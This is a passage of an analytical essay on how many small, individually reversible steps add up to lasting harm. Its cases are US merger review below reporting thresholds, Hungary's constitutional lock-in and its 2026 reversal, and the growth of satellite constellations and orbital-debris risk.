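Connecticut and New York protected their tidal wetlands by law in the 1970s, but Basso and colleagues found that Connecticut's marsh has since grown by 8 per cent while New York's has shrunk by 19 per cent. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service credits Connecticut's law with virtually ending the once-widespread dredging and filling, though it adds that rising seas still damage the marshes.

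These studies are decent evidence that firm limits on filling reduce filling. They are not evidence about cumulative assessment, because none of them compares projects that officials reviewed together with projects they reviewed one at a time. Nationally, the duty to study cumulative harm did not end the loss of salt marsh. The country lost roughly 70,000 acres from 2009 to 2019, according to federal figures in The Maine Monitor, and the 1978 definition was in force the whole time. Some of that loss had nothing to do with federal projects, so NEPA could not have prevented it.

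### A strict rule and its price

The Galway road falls within a veto-only mandate because nobody can restore limestone pavement. A guardian could still have approved it as trivial, as the planning board did, and then approved the next road for the same reason. The CJEU's rule prevents this by counting every permanent loss of a protected habitat, however small. The first loss in a series is then stopped, so the guardian does not have to work out which loss would be one too many or guess how many more applicants will follow.

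But the rule also stops small projects that would do some good. A bypass that Galway's drivers wanted failed because it would have destroyed an area of rock about the size of two football pitches, and it might have been the only road anyone ever proposed there. UK Human Rights Blog notes that the directive had drawn much criticism by its twentieth anniversary, particularly from business.

The European Union can tolerate this strict rule because it covers only listed habitats on mapped sites. Nearly every building project permanently destroys something, if only a particular hedge or an old layer of soil, so a guardian that applied the rule to everything would veto most construction. To avoid this, someone would have to write it a list of things that must not shrink. Article 6(4) also softens the rule by allowing vital projects and requiring new habitat in return. A guardian with only a veto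 could let such a project proceed, but it could not order anyone to create the habitat.

A ban on permanent losses would not stop the farms on the stream, just as it would not stop the Mars towns. The European authority can refuse the eighth farm because it is allowed to count what the other seven already take, a power that a veto-only mandate does not include.

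## Small mergers below the reporting threshold

Merger control in the United States comes close to a working example of a guardian with a veto. Two federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, can go to court to stop one company from buying another if the deal may substantially lessen competition. They mostly judge one deal at a time, and companies don't have to report small ones. In 2001 the reporting threshold rose sharply, so economists could measure what happened when companies no longer had to report many deals that were previously covered.

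### How merger review works

Until the 1970s, companies could complete a merger without telling the government first. Some closed deals quickly and quietly, in so-called midnight mergers, then dragged out the resulting lawsuits while they combined their operations. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times, according to a passage quoted in Stapp (2019), *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*.

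The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required large mergers to be reviewed before they close. Companies planning a deal above a certain size must notify both federal antitrust agencies and wait, usually for 10 to 30 days. The agencies can let the deal close, investigate it, negotiate a divestiture (in which the buyer gives up part of what it wanted to buy) or sue to block it.

The Act changed which deals companies must report, but not which deals are legal. A small merger that destroys competition is as illegal as a large one, and the agencies may challenge it before or after it closes if they find out about it. The smallest deals have always been exempt from reporting. The threshold started at 10 to 15 million dollars, jumped to 50 million in 2001 and has risen with national income since 2005. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* puts the current threshold at 134 million, and higher for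 many deals.

### The 2001 threshold change

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used the jump as a natural experiment, comparing deals that became exempt in 2001 with larger deals that companies had to report before and after the change. The yearly averages below come from his *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
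|---|---|---|
| Reports of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Reports of deals that stayed reportable | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of deals that stayed reportable | 286 | 250 |
| Blocked mergers of any size | 13 | 9 |

Companies also changed which deals they attempted. Wollmann compared mergers between competitors, meaning firms in the same industry, with all other mergers, because mergers of every kind rise and fall with the economy. He did this separately for newly exempt deals and for deals that stayed reportable. When deals above $150 million are left out, competitor mergers rose by 293 a year relative to other mergers in the exempt group and by 58 in the reportable group. The difference, 235 a year, is the estimated effect of the higher threshold. With all deals included, the estimate is 324 a year.

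That is far more than the 13 mergers a year that the agencies had been blocking. Wollmann attributes this to deterrence. Rivals who expect the government to stop their merger don't propose it, so most of the effect of a veto doesn't show up in the record of vetoes. A guardian that refused only a few applications a year might still be deterring hundreds of others.

Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but doubts that they did harm. The industry categories in the study are much wider than real markets. In 52 of 80 criminal cases against cartels in the 1970s, the industry was at least 100 times the size of the market the cartel affected. Two firms in one category may therefore never have competed for a customer. Wollmann wrote that his findings could not show which threshold was best, because he had not weighed the harm against the savings. The national effect was also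 small. The firms bought in the extra mergers had combined sales of 50 to 60 billion dollars over ten years, about 0.25 per cent of American business revenue.

The study probably missed many deals, though, because it had to leave out mergers with no published price, which were about 60 per cent of the total. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), found that the number of these mergers grew nearly 50 per cent from 2001 to 2011 relative to deals with a published price. Law firms had been warning clients that an announcement could alert the agencies to a deal they would otherwise miss.

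He could work out some of the undisclosed prices because listed American companies must report what they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company made one purchase in a year and reported spending 40 million dollars, that was the price. Most of the undisclosed prices fell between 10 and 100 million dollars, so the original law would have required a report for most of these deals. The exemption seems to have led companies to disclose less about the deals that nobody was reviewing.

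### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann's work on dialysis answers much of Stapp's objection because it uses real local markets and measures harm directly. People whose kidneys have failed need dialysis to filter their blood several times a week, so they choose a clinic near home. A local market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. If one bought the other, patients would have no choice of clinic, and the deal would be far too small to report. The government sets most dialysis prices, so clinics attract patients mainly through better care, and a clinic without a rival has less reason to provide it.

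From 1996 to 2017, companies bought or tried to buy about 4,000 clinics, and they had to report only about half of these acquisitions. The FTC prevented around 300. For each acquisition, completed or not, Wollmann calculated how much it would concentrate the local market, using an index that rises by twice the product of the two owners' market shares in percent. A merger of two owners with half the patients each adds 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000 points, while a merger of two owners with a tenth each adds 200.

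The FTC almost never intervened in reported acquisitions that barely changed the concentration index, but it forced divestitures in close to 90 per cent of those that would have created highly concentrated markets. Among acquisitions exempt from reporting, the rate of intervention stayed near zero, even for those that created a local monopoly.

After exempt acquisitions that added more than about 500 points, patient survival over the period measured fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86 per cent, and the hospitalisation rate rose by 4 percentage points from 64 per cent. Patients' health had been stable before these acquisitions, so it is less likely that the buyers had simply picked clinics already in decline.

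Wollmann then modelled what would have happened if companies had reported every dialysis merger and the FTC had treated the small ones as it treated the large ones. He estimates the benefit at about 2.1 billion dollars, mostly in longer lives, and the cost to the agencies at 10 million. The model leaves out firms' spending on paperwork and lawyers. Even if that spending had been a hundred times the agencies' cost, the benefit would have been about twice the combined cost.

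The dialysis results are strong evidence that harmful mergers can fall below size thresholds, but weaker evidence that harm accumulates over a series of mergers. Buying the only other clinic in town does harm even if it is the buyer's first purchase. Such purchases went unreported because the threshold is set in dollars, which are a poor measure of how much choice a town's patients have left.

### The case for leaving small deals alone

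No one has found harm from most small acquisitions. Before 2001, companies reported about 1,732 deals a year of the size that later became exempt, and about 135 of these, or roughly 8 per cent, led to investigations. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that Congress exempted small deals on the assumption that they rarely threaten competition. If that is right, the exemption saves money and avoids delay. It also frees investigators for bigger cases. Dialysis may be unusual, since most businesses compete partly on price and many sell well beyond one town. Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann did the research, described the harm from small mergers in other sectors as an open question.

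Wollmann proposes a much shorter form for small deals, so that the agencies would know about a merger in advance without burdening the companies much. The FTC instead introduced a longer form for deals that companies already report, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026. The agencies have gone back to the old form while the FTC appeals, according to Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0*.

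The exemption matters more because reversing a bad merger, which lawyers call unscrambling the egg, is hard. The agencies can challenge a completed merger, as the FTC did in 2004 with Evanston Northwestern Healthcare's hospital merger (Liebeskind, *Challenges to Consummated Mergers*), but somebody has to notice the merger first. By then the buyer may have merged the staff, closed a site, moved the customers to its own contracts and retired the old name. A court can order a sale, but it needs to find a buyer able to compete, and it can't easily bring back the original company.

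A guardian that can only veto would approve nearly every clinic purchase, as it approved the Mars towns, because the owner could resell the clinic the next day.

### Judging the whole series

Merger review already takes earlier purchases into account, at least partly. Suppose a town has ten equal clinics and one owner buys another clinic every year. The first purchase adds 200 points to the concentration index, the second 400 and the third 600, because the buyer's market share includes everything it bought before. An agency that reviewed these purchases one at a time would see each do more damage than the last. The guardian on Mars had no such measure, because it compared each new town only with the ships available to empty it.

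Regulators can't use the concentration index to track the combined effect of a buyer's purchases if nobody reports them. They can also miss that effect if the buyer spreads the purchases over many towns, since a first purchase in a new town doesn't raise the index there, even though the buyer may be gaining power over insurers across the state.

The FTC and the Department of Justice tried to fill this gap in their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which explain how they decide what to challenge. Under Guideline 8, when a merger is part of a series or pattern of acquisitions, they may judge the effect of the whole series. The National Law Review advises companies that this can include past, current and planned purchases. The agencies could therefore challenge a company's tenth purchase even if they would have accepted the same purchase as its first.

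Guideline 8 has survived a change of government. In February 2025 the heads of both agencies announced that they would keep using the 2023 Guidelines, according to The Fashion Law's *Merger Guidelines*, and a law-firm review published by Mondaq, *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), still treats them as current in the third quarter of 2026. Their effect on enforcement is less clear. Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, lists the mechanism for challenging serial acquisitions as one of the Guidelines' innovations, but his draft reports a "null result" for the technology sector. The Guidelines don't bind courts. Guideline 8 lets the agencies assess together the purchases they know about, but it doesn't require anyone to report a small deal.

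The best-known court challenge to a series of small mergers concerns anaesthetists in Texas. In September 2023 the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP) and Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that created it, alleging that they had bought the largest anaesthesia practice in Houston and then added others across the state, a strategy known as a roll-up. The FTC counted more than a dozen practices with 1,000 doctors and 750 nurses, according to Godoy's Reuters report, *La FTC règle une affaire contre une société d'anesthésie*. The FTC (2026) says the purchases took a decade and cost Texans tens of millions of dollars more each year.

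The case has produced no final judgment on whether the series was illegal. In 2024 a judge dismissed Welsh Carson from the case (Mintz, *Private Equity Firm Rolled Out of FTC Suit*, 2024), and the firm settled separately with the FTC in 2025. In April 2026 USAP reached an agreement in principle. The FTC said the terms, which are confidential for now, would restore a competitive market, and that it would return to court if USAP failed to carry them out. USAP (2026) said it had strong defences and would not admit fault in any final settlement. The *Order Granting Joint Motion to Stay Litigation* (2026) then paused the case until 18 November 2026.

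If the settlement breaks up the roll-up, it will be an example of undoing a series of mergers. The company grew over a decade, and the breakup will have taken more than three years of litigation on top of that.

Until January 2026, companies in Australia could choose whether to notify the competition regulator of a merger. They must now report deals above set thresholds, and the regime adds up a buyer's deals over three years, so several small purchases can together trigger a report. This avoids a weakness of Guideline 8, under which the regulator has to discover the series for itself. The rule has been in force for nine months, too short a time to show whether it changes what buyers do.

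The length of the window determines which buyers must report. With a three-year window and a threshold of 50 million dollars in combined sales, a buyer that acquires a firm with sales of 12 million every eight months must report its fifth purchase, which brings the three-year total to 60 million. A buyer that acquires one every ten months never makes more than four purchases in any three-year period, for a total of 48 million. It could acquire twelve firms in ten years, with combined sales of 144 million, and never file a report. A ten-year window would require it to report the fifth purchase, but would also cover many ordinary businesses that had grown slowly and harmed nobody.

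## Hungary from 2010 to 2026: lawful steps and their reversal

The term salami-slicing comes from Hungarian politics. In the free election of November 1945 the Smallholders' Party won 57 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17 per cent. The Communist leader, Mátyás Rákosi, had the backing of the political police and the Soviet army, but rather than ban the Smallholders, he first pressed them to expel twenty of their own members of parliament. The police then claimed to have uncovered a conspiracy that implicated more of them, and in 1947 the Communists forced out the Smallholder prime minister. By 1949 voters could choose only a single list. Rákosi later described this as cutting his opponents away like slices of salami.

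Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026 without the support of a foreign army, and it kept holding elections. It changed the state mostly by passing laws, which a later parliament could in principle repeal. Its rule is therefore a better test than Rákosi's of what reversible steps can add up to.

### The steps after 2010

Fidesz returned to power on widespread discontent with the governing coalition after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the country report BTI (2026). It won about 53 per cent of the vote and, under an electoral law written by earlier parliaments, 68 per cent of the seats. Two-thirds of the seats were enough to replace the constitution, and most of the main changes followed within two years.

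| Step | Date | Counterpart elsewhere | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constitution, passed by parliament alone | Adopted April 2011, in force January 2012 | Germany also adopted its constitution without a referendum | Two-thirds of parliament |
| Constitutional Court with less power over tax and budget laws, 15 judges instead of 11, and 12-year terms | 2010–2012 | German constitutional judges also serve 12 years | Two-thirds of parliament, or wait for terms to end |
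| Electoral law with a single round and a bonus for the winner | December 2011 | Greece gives the leading party extra seats | Two-thirds of parliament |
| Judges retire at 62 instead of 70 | January 2012 | Many countries set a retirement age for judges | Parliament replaced the rule in 2013 |
| More subjects that only a two-thirds majority can legislate on | 2011–2012 | Spain requires an absolute majority for some laws | Two-thirds of parliament |
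| Loyal officials in posts with terms of six, nine or twelve years | From 2010 | Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14 years | Two-thirds of parliament, or wait |
| Media Council with power to punish broadcasters and newspapers | 2010 | Most European countries have a broadcasting regulator | Two-thirds of parliament, or wait |

Hungarians vote for a local candidate and for a national party list. If a party's local candidate gets 30,000 votes and the runner-up gets 20,000, the runner-up's votes count towards their party's national list, as in some other mixed systems. Under the winner's bonus, the winning party's list also gets the 9,999 votes that its candidate did not need. A party that wins most districts therefore gains list seats as well.

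Every step in the table was reversible. A guardian that checked each step alone would have found a way to reverse it, because Fidesz had just shown that a party could win two-thirds of the seats. But the steps made reversal harder because, as with the housing estates, the early ones changed who could undo the later ones. In 2009 an ordinary majority could have changed many of the rules on public finances or state property, but after 2012 a party could win an election and form a government and still lack the votes to change them.

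These steps continued for more than a decade. In 2018 owners friendly to Fidesz gave more than 400 media outlets to one foundation, and the government exempted the transfer from merger review. From 2020 parliament kept renewing a state of emergency. The government later handed 21 universities and other public institutions to private foundations. Near the end of its rule, it set up a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate people for foreign influence.

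### Scheppele's Frankenstate

Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar of constitutional law and politics, called this kind of state a "Frankenstate" in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013). She argued that it consists of "perfectly reasonable pieces" that do harm through the way they interact. In her view, governance checklists do not work. A reviewer can confirm that a country has a constitutional court, a media regulator and everything else on the list without asking what the institutions do together.

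The budget rules that Fidesz left behind are a good example of cumulative lock-in (Scheppele 2026, *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*). The constitution required a three-member Fiscal Council to consent to every budget, and it let the president dissolve parliament if no budget had passed by 31 March. Fiscal councils are common, though most only give advice, and a budget deadline is sensible. But Fidesz had chosen the president and appointed all three council members, whose terms ended in 2029, 2031 and 2034. In any year that another party governed, two council members could refuse its budget, and the president could then dissolve parliament after the deadline, forcing a new election.

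Scheppele's argument needs two qualifications. Some of the pieces were objectionable by themselves, and courts said so. Also, any constitution's rules can combine badly if one imagines hostile people in every office, and nobody ever used the budget trap. The risk was more than theoretical because the same party had filled all the offices at once, for terms that would outlast the next parliament. A reviewer could have checked that in 2012 without guessing at anyone's motives, but only by looking at the terms of office, the budget rules and the appointments together.

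### Why winning single cases did not stop the series

European courts ruled against some of these measures. The best-known ruling concerned the retirement age for judges. When Hungary lowered it from 70 to 62, roughly a tenth of the country's judges had to leave within a year, many of them senior judges who ran courts. The European Commission sued Hungary in the Court of Justice of the European Union and won in November 2012.

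The Commission had sued over age discrimination because EU employment law clearly covered it but had no rule against filling a judiciary with allies. The CJEU found that Hungary could not justify such an abrupt cut in the judges' retirement age, especially as it was about to raise the general pension age. Parliament then passed a new retirement law and let the judges come back, but those who had led courts could regain those positions only if nobody had filled them. The government therefore obeyed the ruling while keeping much of what it had gained from the unlawful rule. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), it also lifted an age limit in 2013 so that five Constitutional Court judges it preferred could stay.

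The case of András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, took even longer. The government removed him three years before his term ended, after he had criticised the judicial reforms. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that this had violated his rights, as AP (2026) reports. Hungary appealed and lost in 2016. By then his term would have ended, and someone else had held the post for more than four years.

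These courts ruled only on the questions applicants brought, each of which concerned one measure or one person. The government could lose a case, change the measure and move on to the next. It could also point to a country with a similar rule. In 2016 Scheppele proposed that the Commission bundle related violations into a single "systemic" case, which would have tested the measures as a series. A court that found a pattern could then have demanded a remedy for all of it.

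The EU had a procedure for judging the steps together. Under Article 7 of its founding treaty, four-fifths of the governments can declare that a member is at clear risk of seriously breaching the EU's values. To suspend its voting rights, the other governments must first agree unanimously that a breach exists. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018, eight years after the first step. Ministers held hearings for years but never imposed a sanction. Until 2023, Poland's government was also in conflict with the EU and friendly to Hungary, and one vote was enough to prevent a unanimous finding.

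From December 2022 the EU put more pressure on Hungary by freezing large sums until the government met conditions on corruption, judicial independence and academic freedom. It could not recover all the money by fixing only one of these problems. Orbán nevertheless stayed in office for more than three years after the freeze.

### The 2026 election and the 17th Amendment

On 12 April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats (71 per cent), eight more than a two-thirds majority requires. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, the legal scholar Sadurski (2026) points out that Tisza won 54 per cent of the vote. Fidesz had won 68 per cent of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2022.

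Fidesz's electoral law therefore helped give Tisza a majority large enough to dismantle Fidesz's system. In a proportional system, Tisza would have won about 110 seats, enough to govern but more than twenty short of the number needed to change the constitution. Fidesz also had not reached MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, even though each victory had given it four more years to prepare for the next election.

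Undoing the steps took more than repealing laws. The new government's first bill ended the state of emergency but ran to sixty pages, because many emergency decrees had to stay in force until something replaced them. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Earlier terms count, so Orbán, who had served for twenty years, cannot return.

The 17th Amendment to the constitution followed in July. OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), by a Polish research institute, sets out its main effects:

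- It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had elected in 2024. His successor serves until a new constitution takes effect, and for five years at most.
- It brought back a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president. It cut terms from twelve years to nine and restored the court's full power to review tax and budget laws.
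- It moved public finances, state property and sales of farmland back to ordinary majority voting, and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto.
- It limited members of parliament to twelve years, counting past terms, from the next election.

Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Sulyok had refused to resign, but he signed the amendment, saying he respected the letter of the law and had no choice. He left office on 20 July. On 11 August parliament elected András Baka, the judge Fidesz had removed, as president.

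This went faster than Scheppele had expected. Before the vote, she wrote that Sulyok and the Constitutional Court would almost surely stall the most important reforms. She also mentioned a rule that made stalling harder, Fidesz's 2013 ban on the Court reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. Democrats criticised the ban at the time, but in 2026 it weakened the legal defence of the people Fidesz had appointed.

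### Objections to the method

Human Rights Watch agreed that the new government had a mandate to repair the damage but objected to its methods. The organisation's Benjamin Ward said that in a state that respects the rule of law, "the ends do not justify the means". The government chose to amend the constitution instead of using its existing procedure for impeaching a president. It published the amendment on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. The age limit for Constitutional Court judges resembled the 2011 rule that had forced out senior judges. The court's president, Péter Polt, was 70, and Magyar had said openly that he wanted him gone.

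The government answered that it had to act before the long consultation on a new constitution began, because officials loyal to Fidesz could otherwise paralyse the state. Magyar also argued that Sulyok had failed to stand in the way of Orbán's antidemocratic measures, and that voters had known he intended to remove him. Fidesz called the amendment an "unprecedented" assault on the democratic order, a claim that is hard to accept because Fidesz itself had cut short the chief justice's term.

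The government has a good answer on impeachment. The Constitutional Court would have conducted the process, and Fidesz had chosen its judges, so the government would have needed their permission to replace the president while also wanting to replace them. Its answer on the five days is weaker. The budget deadline was more than eight months away, and a few more weeks of consultation would probably have done little harm, although Hungary did need quick reforms to claim EU recovery money that summer.

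Critics whom OSW cites worry most that the next party with two-thirds of the seats can now say that removing a president by amendment is normal practice. Sadurski is similarly concerned that Magyar has used Fidesz's own methods against it. If the baseline is 2010, the new rules for the Constitutional Court mostly restore what was there before. It is just as accurate to start from May 2026 and say that a new majority shortened the careers of judges and officials it disliked. A guardian would have to choose a baseline before it could say whether the amendment was another step toward lock-in or a repair.

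### Poland, and how long recoveries last

With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have been in much the same position as Donald Tusk's government in Poland. The Law and Justice party ran Poland from 2015 to 2023 and captured the public media, the prosecution service and much of the judiciary. It never had the votes to rewrite the constitution, and it governed for half as long as Fidesz, so there was less to undo. In October 2023 Tusk's coalition won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, short of the 276 needed to override a presidential veto.

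The president was an ally of Law and Justice, and so was his successor, who narrowly won the 2025 election. The Constitutional Tribunal, full of judges appointed while Law and Justice governed, could block any law the president did sign. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, rejected the coalition's first plan for the judiciary because it would have breached existing Polish laws. Scheppele complains that the commission had told the previous government not to pass those laws. She finds that the coalition has made only modest gains three years into its four-year term.

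The damage was deeper in Hungary, but its reversal was faster. How quickly a country can undo a series of lawful steps seems to depend less on the number of steps than on whether the next government has a large enough majority to undo them. Two countries are too few to establish this, but the mechanism is clear enough. It means that nobody could have said in 2020 whether Hungary had passed its point of no return, because that depended on the size of the majority in 2026.

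Larger studies suggest that countries often recover and then relapse. Scheppele reports two from 2025. In one, Marina Nord and colleagues examined 102 cases between 1900 and 2023 in which a country turned back from a slide towards autocracy. Nearly 70 per cent became democracies. Of the 45 countries that had been democracies before the slide, 39 had suffered a complete breakdown, and 33 of those became democracies again.

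Building on the same data, Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr found that 90 per cent of the democracies that had recovered in this way over the last thirty years declined again within five years.

The second figure is alarming, but a new slide does not always end in autocracy. The figure would also be more informative if compared with the rate for democracies that had never slid before. It is consistent with the cases Scheppele compares with Hungary. In the United States, voters returned Donald Trump after one term out of office. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro received a 27-year sentence for trying to overturn an election, and Congress has already cut it to two years. In Hungary, Orbán still leads Fidesz, which won 38 per cent of the vote in April. The country's recovery was seven months old in December 2026, far too recent to count as one of the exceptions.

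### The new constitution

The government wants to replace the 2011 constitution. Ancsy (2026), in *Magyar Péter bízik az alkotmányozást felügyelő testület szeptemberi létrejöttében*, reported that Magyar hoped to have a supervising body in place by the end of September, with members from the Constitutional Court, the Academy of Sciences and the law faculties. The process started later, and he announced its launch on 2 December. Infostart's *Bejelentés* (2026) quotes him as saying that it will take at least a year and that only a referendum can give Hungary a real constitution.

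A bill on the procedure was due to go out for public comment the same week. HírTV's *Eladósodni nem akar Magyar Péter, mégis új uniós hitelre jelentkezett a Tisza-kormány* (2026), which is critical of the government, asked who would write the draft and what part the opposition would play. Magyar had not yet answered either question.

The referendum could fail even if most voters like the text. It is valid only if at least half of the 8.1 million eligible voters cast a valid vote, which means a little over 4 million. Tisza won 3.3 million votes in April. *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026), in Magyar Nemzet, another newspaper critical of the government, points out that the opposition could make the referendum invalid by staying at home. Tisza has enough seats to pass a constitution without a referendum, as Fidesz did. If it keeps its promise to hold one, the quorum gives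 it a reason to win over some of its opponents.

Some signs suggest that the new majority will accept limits. In November President Baka, whom Tisza had elected three months earlier, sent a law on checking politicians' wealth back to parliament, according to TASR's *Začne sa najdlhšia schôdza maďarského parlamentu*. That month Márton Melléthei-Barna, a deputy leader of Tisza's parliamentary group, called for an entirely new electoral system and said he would personally support abolishing the winner's bonus, according to Portfolio's *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza* (2026). He also wants to replace the National Election Commission, which still includes members Fidesz appointed for nine years.

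Abolishing the bonus would make it harder for any party to do what Fidesz did in 2011 or what Tisza did in 2026, because a party with 54 per cent of the vote would be less likely to win two-thirds of the seats. This is why Tisza's plan to review which laws need a two-thirds majority matters. If fewer laws need one, an ordinary majority could undo more of what the last government did, but a future government like Orbán's could also change more with an ordinary majority.

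## Satellites and space resources: capture by repeated small claims

Nobody can own an orbit under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to appropriate any part of space. Operators can also bring a working satellite down from low Earth orbit, the region below about 2,000 kilometres. Even so, SpaceX probably runs more than half of all satellites. The European Space Agency counted 16,910 in orbit in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). SpaceX's Starlink internet network had 10,413 by June, according to iTnews' *SpaceX applies to launch 100,000 Gen3 Starlink satellites* (2026), and just over 11,000 by late November.

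### Licences, filings and deadlines

A satellite needs radio frequencies to communicate with the ground, so American companies must apply to the radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), before operating one. Governments also file their companies' planned orbits and frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. In many frequency bands, the network filed first has priority, and later networks must avoid interfering with it.

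Deadlines discourage companies from reserving frequencies they never use, but they also reward companies for filling their orbits quickly. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines for Starmind, SpaceX's plan for a million solar-powered data centres in orbit, which the FCC approved on 25 November 2026. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If it misses a deadline, the authorisation lapses, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). To go from 100,000 satellites to 500,000 in three years, SpaceX would have to add about 365 a day. Amazon doubts that SpaceX can deploy all of them.

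Operators must also remove their satellites from orbit after their missions end. The usual guideline for low orbit allows 25 years, and some regulators, including the FCC, have cut this to five. At 550 kilometres, where many Starlink satellites fly, thin air drags a dead satellite down within several years. At 1,000 kilometres it would stay up for about a thousand years, so removal depends on the satellite still being able to steer.

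Each satellite at 550 kilometres is a reversible step, but the operator can keep the fleet the same size by replacing satellites as they come down. If they last five years, a network of 11,000 needs about six replacements a day. The operator can follow the removal rule for every satellite and still keep the orbit full. A regulator could end the fleet in about five years by refusing the replacements, but millions of customers would lose their connection, and refusing becomes harder as the number of customers grows.

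The FCC has approved Starlink's growth in batches. In January 2026 the FCC (2026) allowed 7,500 more second-generation satellites on top of an earlier 7,500 and deferred its decision on the rest. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* reports that the regulator considered the design largely unproven in orbit and wanted performance data before allowing more. This is a sensible way to learn about a new satellite, but the next batch still starts from a fleet that the regulator has already accepted.

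SpaceX's largest application since then, apart from Starmind, is for 100,000 third-generation Starlink satellites. It was still under review on 3 October, the date of CSE's *Comment on the SpaceX Starlink Gen3 VLEO Application to the U.S. FCC* (2026).

Some cumulative effects fall outside the FCC's review. The Secure World Foundation, a space sustainability group, asked the agency to assess the "cumulative impacts on dark and quiet skies" of the planned data centres. The FCC answered that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. It also declined to do a full environmental review, citing an October policy that NEPA does not cover activities in space because they happen outside American territory, according to РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*.

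### When collisions outpace drag

Low orbit also has a physical threshold, above which debris keeps growing even if nobody launches anything again. Air drag removes a roughly fixed share of the debris at a given altitude each year. Collisions grow with the square of the number of objects, because doubling the number of objects also doubles how many others each one can hit. Suppose drag removes 1 per cent of the objects at some altitude every year. With 1,000 objects, drag removes 10 a year and collisions add 2 fragments. With 5,000, the threshold in this example, drag removes 50 and collisions add 50. With 10,000, drag removes 100 and collisions add 200. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described this runaway growth in 1978, and people now usually call it the Kessler syndrome.

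Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies. SIDC's *What floats around comes around* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate of room for about 72,000 satellites before runaway collisions might start. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) cite simulations in which altitudes above 600 to 800 kilometres have already passed the threshold, and a 2025 analysis that reached the same conclusion about Starlink's main shell. They doubt that low orbit has a single well-defined capacity, because capacity depends on the kinds of objects in orbit, how well operators look after them and how much damage people will tolerate. The early phase of a runaway takes decades to centuries, so people could cross the threshold without noticing.

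Most of Starmind would fly in the region where those simulations already show a runaway. iXBT's *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), citing SpaceX's documents, puts 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX must still file a final debris plan before it launches anything above 600 kilometres, so nearly the whole constellation depends on a later decision. SpaceX had asked to leave some dead satellites in disposal orbits around the Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun, but the FCC wanted more evidence.

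SpaceX has promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). That testing should catch early failures. If one satellite in a hundred failed later, each generation of a million would leave 10,000 dead ones behind, more than half the number of satellites in orbit in February.

### The CRASH Clock

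Thiele and colleagues proposed the CRASH Clock to measure how much low orbit depends on satellites steering correctly. It estimates the expected time until a possible collision if every satellite stopped manoeuvring, perhaps because of a severe solar storm or a software failure. They divide low orbit into shells one kilometre thick, calculate the density of tracked objects in each shell, and treat the objects like gas molecules moving at random. They count a possible collision when two satellites or rocket bodies pass within 10 metres of each other, when one of these passes within 5 metres of a piece of debris, or when two pieces of debris pass within 10 centimetres of each other.

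For satellites of one kind, the expected number of encounters per second in a shell is ½n²AvV, where n is the number of satellites per unit of volume, A the collision area, v their typical relative speed and V the shell's volume. Around 550 kilometres, the paper uses one satellite per 5 million cubic kilometres, a collision area of 300 square metres and a relative speed of 10 kilometres per second. Each satellite sweeps through about 260 cubic kilometres a day, so it would come dangerously close to another about once every 53 years. But a shell 30 kilometres thick holds about 3,600 satellites, so a pass that close would happen somewhere in the shell about every 11 days.

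Summing over all shells and object types gives the values below. Some come from the project's website, the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026). The last column is 1 − e^(−1/τ), where τ is the Clock's value in days.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| 1 January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| 1 January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
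| 1 January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| 25 June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| 4 May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

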